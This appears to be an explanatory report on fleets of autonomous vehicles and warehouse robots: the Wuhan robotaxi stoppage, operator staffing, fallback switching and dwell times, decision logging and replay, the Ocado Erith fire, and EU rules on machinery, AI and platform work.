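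Accounts of the cause conflict. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's servers. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that a Baidu engineer ordered the cars to stop in order to collect data. By September, Baidu had partly restarted the service but had not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

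Under either account, the cars stopped without first reaching a safe place to stop. In simplex terms, a car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road is outside R. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft Chinese standard would require vehicles to handle a lost connection or failed remote help on their own.

A stopped vehicle cannot always wait indefinitely. Several Waymo cars had to be towed after their batteries ran out in heavy traffic on 4 July 2026, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*.

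### How many people a fleet needs

Requests for help can swamp a warehouse operator in the same way. Suppose each of N robots drives for a time T, then stops and waits for one of c people, who takes a time s to deal with it. Once the people are constantly busy, each robot's average wait in the queue is

Ns/c − T − s.

If one operator handles 120 robots, each request takes 20 seconds, and each robot drives for ten minutes between requests, the wait is almost 30 minutes. Each robot would stand still for three-quarters of the time. Four operators could keep up on average, but the warehouse would need 18 if a fault made every robot send a request after two minutes of driving.

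Few companies would keep 14 extra people on standby for a rare fault, so the number of requests has to fall. One answer can cover all robots with the same problem, as Waymo's blackout marking does. A robot that gets no answer within a set time can move to a parking place, if it has a safe way to get there. If the queue keeps growing, the operator can stop giving out new tasks before most of the fleet is waiting.

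### Switching back and forth

A successful fallback can remove the condition that triggered the alarm. If the program then immediately returns control to the learned policy, the condition may recur.

In the crowded-area example, suppose the fallback takes over at 24 robots and gives back control at 23. The fallback needs about 50 seconds to remove that one robot, and the learned policy, which adds two a minute, brings the number back to 24 in 30 seconds, so control would switch more than once a minute. If the fallback kept control until only ten robots remained, it would run for about six minutes, and the learned policy would then take seven minutes to reach 24 again.

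Rapid switching can be harmful even when both planners work well, because each change disrupts routes. Suppose every switch raises the number of delayed robots by half, and that number then halves every five minutes. With a switch every two minutes, delays grow by about 14% from one switch to the next. With at least three minutes between switches, they stop growing. In general, if each switch multiplies the disturbance by μ and it then decays at a rate λ, the time τ between switches must satisfy

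μe^(−λτ) < 1, or τ > ln(μ)/λ.

Control theorists call this minimum time a dwell time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a paper on simplex architectures with several candidate controllers, cites work by Morse that uses the term.

The delay should apply only to the return to the learned policy, because a switch to the fallback may have to happen immediately, while recovery is still possible. The dwell time should also be long enough for an operator to see whether a switch has worked. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, an operator who judged the new planner after ten cycles would have seen no recovery yet. If the same alarm returns several times in a shift, the program should leave the fallback in control until an engineer has found the cause.

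False alarms reduce output more when dwell times are long. If each alarm puts the fallback in control for ten minutes, ten false alarms a day would keep it running for 100 minutes, or 7% of the day. On the Symbotic-style map, where the "farthest first" fallback is 13% slower, the fleet would lose about 1% of its output. With 400 alarms spread over the day, the fallback would run almost all the time.

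## What must be recorded for an audit, and who requires it?

An engineer may investigate a recurring alarm days later, when the fleet is already running a different network. Saving the routes alone is not enough, because random draws, rounding and computing time can produce different routes for the same floor. The software has to save everything that affected the decision. European law also requires some records, but far fewer than an engineer would want.

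### What it takes to replay one decision

A fleet of 120 robots running RL-RH-PP with its default settings, at 1.25 seconds per step, replans every 6.25 seconds, or 13,824 times a day. The table gives the estimated size of a full record for one replanning cycle, assuming two bytes for each robot number or cell and eight for each time.

| Record | Arithmetic | Bytes per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's number, cell, heading, status and next five goals, and the times when its report left the robot and reached the planner | 120 × 32 | 3,840 |
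| Candidate priority orders | 5 × 120 × 2 | 1,200 |
| Candidate plans | 5 × 120 × 20 × 2 | 24,000 |
| Final plan, after the repair routine | 120 × 20 × 2 | 4,800 |
| Executed commands, with start and finish times | 120 × 5 × 20 | 12,000 |
| Model, map and software versions, random seed, candidate costs, and whether the search hit its time limit | allowance | 200 |
| Total | | 46,040 |

The daily log is then 46,040 × 13,824 bytes, or about 0.64 gigabytes. A year of logs takes 232 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. By comparison, a security camera recording at 2 megabits per second produces 21.6 gigabytes a day. Even writing the same record ten times a second would produce only about 40 gigabytes a day.

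The network's scores would take more space than everything else. Each order requires 120 draws, with one fewer robot to score each time, so five orders involve 36,300 scores per cycle. At four bytes each, that adds 2 gigabytes a day. Engineers can leave most of them out if the saved model and seed reproduce them, but they should keep the two highest scores at each draw to identify near-ties.

Several of these records are easy to get wrong. The log must contain the positions that the planner used, even if they were out of date. If a robot's report arrived after planning began, the planner used the previous one, and a replay with the correct position would give a different plan. The clocks must also agree. Half a second is 40% of the time a robot needs to cross a cell, so an error of that size is enough to reverse the apparent order in which two robots reached a crossing.

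If the search hit its time limit, the log should record how many candidates the search had evaluated, so that a replay on a faster computer stops at the same point. The map version has to include temporary closures. The log also needs the plans from before and after the repair routine, because comparing them shows what the collision shield changed.

An operator can test the log by replaying a random sample of cycles every night. If 1% of cycles cannot be reproduced, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. A mismatch means the log is missing something that affects the plan.

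### From a replay to a cause

A successful replay shows that the log is complete, but not why the planner produced the result. To look for a cause, an engineer can run a counterfactual replay, which means changing one input and rerunning the planner with the others unchanged.

In the earlier example of three robots and a one-lane aisle, the order A, B, C made robot C arrive at step 16, although its shortest path takes six steps. An exact replay gives step 16 again. Four different changes would each have brought C to its goal sooner:

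| Change | C arrives at step |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Rank B above A | 12 |
| Remove A | 11 |
| Remove B | 7 |
| Rank C first | 6 |

Removing A saves C five steps and removing B saves it nine, although C lost only ten steps in total. The savings overlap because C was waiting for B while B was waiting for A, so an investigator cannot divide the delay between the two robots by adding up the results. Each robot is a cause in the sense that C would have arrived earlier if that robot had been absent. Which cause is worth acting on depends on what engineers can change. They cannot remove robots that have work to do, but they can change how the planner ranks them.

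Random draws make it harder to compare plans made with and without a particular robot. If an engineer removes one of 120 robots, the network makes 119 draws per order instead of 120, so the saved seed's random numbers go to different draws, and the plan can change for reasons unrelated to the missing robot. A fairer test runs the network with and without the robot on, say, 100 different seeds and compares the averages.

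### Why the rest of the log no longer applies

A counterfactual replay is most reliable for a single cycle. If C leaves the aisle four steps earlier, it reaches the next crossing at a different time, and other robots may have to wait for it. The next replanning cycle then starts from a floor state that never occurred. C may also receive a task that, in the log, went to another robot.

If an investigator changed C's route but left all other recorded movements the same, the replay could therefore show C colliding with robots that would have been elsewhere, or omit a jam that the new route would have caused. From the first changed cycle on, the investigator needs a simulator. It can still use some recorded data, such as orders and motor failures, because customers would probably have placed the same orders and a worn motor would probably have failed at about the same time. Task assignments and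 traffic delays have to be simulated.

The investigator should first run the simulator repeatedly without changes. If the recorded jam appears in 80 of 100 unchanged runs but in only 20 of 100 runs with a different ranking, that is good evidence that the ranking contributed. If the jam appears in only five of the unchanged runs, either the jam was bad luck or the simulator leaves out something important, and a changed run without a jam is weak evidence that the change prevented it. Long simulations are also less reliable than short ones, since even one-minute forecasts of a real floor are rough.

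### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, London, where the online grocer Ocado uses robots that drive on a grid. The London Fire Brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). About 800 staff were evacuated (CIR Magazine, *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*).

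Ocado became more definite about the cause over the following days. Early on, it said the incident "appears to have been caused" by a collision of three robots, wording that appears in Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*. On 26 July, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to the collision without that qualification. It also reported that nobody was hurt and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. A day later, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear.

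The only evidence for the collision is therefore the company's own statement. Ocado did not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire, and it did not mention its routing software. Nothing in these accounts justifies blaming a learned policy. Warehouse fires can also have causes unrelated to routing. CIR Magazine attributes the loss of Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019 to an electrical fault.

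With a full log, investigators of a collision like this one could narrow down the explanation:

| What the log shows | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| Two robots had commands to enter the same cell at the same time | The planner and its collision shield |
| The commands were compatible, but a robot was not where it reported | Position sensors |
| A command to stop reached the robot too late | The wireless network |
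| The command arrived in time, but the robot kept moving | Brakes, wheels or motor |

Only the first result would point to the planning software, and even then a working shield should have blocked the move, whatever the network proposed. The robots should also send their records to a computer elsewhere as they drive, since a fire can destroy anything stored on board.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

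The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is the most important law for warehouse robots in Europe and applies from 20 January 2027. It treats machines that work together under common control as a single machine, so the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover interactions between robots. A company that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The regulation does not cover most road vehicles.

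The Regulation requires two kinds of log. Manufacturers must make it possible to trace the version of safety software, and any related intervention, for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. Both logs are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. These provisions give an injured worker, an insurer or a warehouse operator no right to the data, so a company that buys a fleet should secure access in its contract.

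How much of a learned routing system this covers depends partly on the term "self-evolving", which is not in the Regulation's list of definitions. A network like RL-RH-PP's stays fixed after training. A commercial blog post by Cristal Standards (2025) favors a broad reading that includes such networks, because their behavior evolved during training. But the Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" during its life, which fits better with systems that keep changing. A cautious manufacturer would keep the records until official guidance or a court settles the question.

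It also depends on what counts as a safety function, which the Regulation defines as a function that reduces a risk to people's health. A priority order that affects only throughput is not a safety function. A collision shield arguably is, even if no people enter the robots' area, because a collision between robots at Erith led to the evacuation of about 800 people.

If the shield is a safety function and the fleet counts as self-evolving, the company has to record the shield's decisions even though it is a conventional program. Saving the plan before and after each repair would take about 133 megabytes a day in the example fleet, a fifth of the full log. The law would not clearly require the company to record the losing candidates or the network's scores, which an engineer needs to find out why the planner chose a given plan.

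Before a manufacturer can sell a learned component that itself ensures a safety function, such as detecting people, an independent body must take part in assessing it.

The Regulation also requires that, where autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function, it must give a person a complete and accurate view of the machines' movements and raise an alert when something needs attention. Through this function, the supervisor may only stop a machine, start it or move it to a safe position, so choosing a new route requires a different control. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. A failure of the supervision system could therefore stop a whole fleet, and the manufacturer must make sure that such a stop is safe.

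Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also show operators what it will do and why, in a form they can understand. The Regulation does not specify how detailed or accurate the reason must be. "Making way for another robot" might satisfy the requirement, even if nobody knows why the network ranked the other robot higher.

### ISO 3691-4 and the AI Act

ISO 3691-4 is an international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. It covers functions such as braking, speed control and detecting people, and the tests that show they work. It applies whether the control system is on the truck or elsewhere. It excludes trucks steered only by rails or other mechanical guides, so it probably doesn't cover robots like those at Erith. Because the standard is about the truck's safety functions, a fleet could meet it without being able to replay a routing decision. Compliance is voluntary unless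 a law or contract requires it.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

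The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including log-keeping rules, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover high-risk AI that is itself a machine or a safety component of one. A network that only ranks robots for throughput will probably remain outside their scope.

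The list of high-risk uses includes software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behavior or personal traits. Dispatch software that gives more trips to drivers who rarely refuse them could qualify, while software that assigns trips by distance alone probably would not. The list also includes safety components for managing road traffic, but a company that routes its own cars does not normally manage traffic for everyone else.

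| Software | Machinery Regulation | ISO 3691-4 | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ranks warehouse robots, with a separate shield | Covers the fleet, and possibly requires a record of the shield's decisions | Covers the trucks' safety functions | Probably do not apply |
| Learned system that keeps warehouse robots from hitting people | Covers it, with an independent assessment | Covers the function | Equivalent rules due by August 2028 |
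| Dispatcher for human drivers | Does not apply | Does not apply | May apply from December 2027 |
| Route planner for robotaxis | Generally does not apply | Does not apply | Probably do not apply |

The Omnibus also lets a company keep selling a high-risk system without new obligations if it sold the first unit of that type before the relevant date and has not significantly changed the design. A company that retrains its network every month could lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant change.

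### Drivers who take their assignments from software

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives people who deliver food or drive passengers through an app stronger rights to an explanation than a warehouse operator has. Its rules on automated decisions also protect self-employed drivers and explicitly cover software that assigns work.

A platform must tell drivers which main parameters its software uses and how much each matters. Drivers can ask for an explanation of any decision that significantly affects them and talk to a contact person who has the training and authority to clarify it. If they ask for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. People with the authority to override the software must oversee it, and the platform must evaluate the effects of its decisions at least every two years. Only a human may decide to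 suspend or close an account.

The Directive does not cover employers that are not digital labor platforms, or fleets without drivers. It is less clear about navigation, since a single choice of street may not affect a driver enough to give a right to an explanation. But platforms must assess whether their automated systems endanger the health and safety of workers with an employment relationship. That assessment would cover routes or delivery times that push them to drive dangerously.

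Explaining an assignment can require data about other drivers. Suppose a dispatcher gives driver 1 a score of 9 for request X and 7 for request Y, and gives driver 2 scores of 8 and 2. Sending driver 1 to X and driver 2 to Y totals 11, while the reverse totals 15. Driver 1 therefore loses request X despite having the highest score for it, because driver 2 was a poor match for Y. To explain this, the platform has to keep every score from that round. The Directive does not prescribe such a log or a retention period, but courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence it holds.

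Most drivers cannot yet rely on these rules. A directive binds governments, and a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it becomes national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into law.

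Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can now open proceedings against the countries that missed the deadline, and those proceedings can end in fines. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a separate directive on whistleblowers. Until the remaining countries act, a platform may owe a driver in Milan an explanation under this Directive that it does not yet owe a driver in Berlin.
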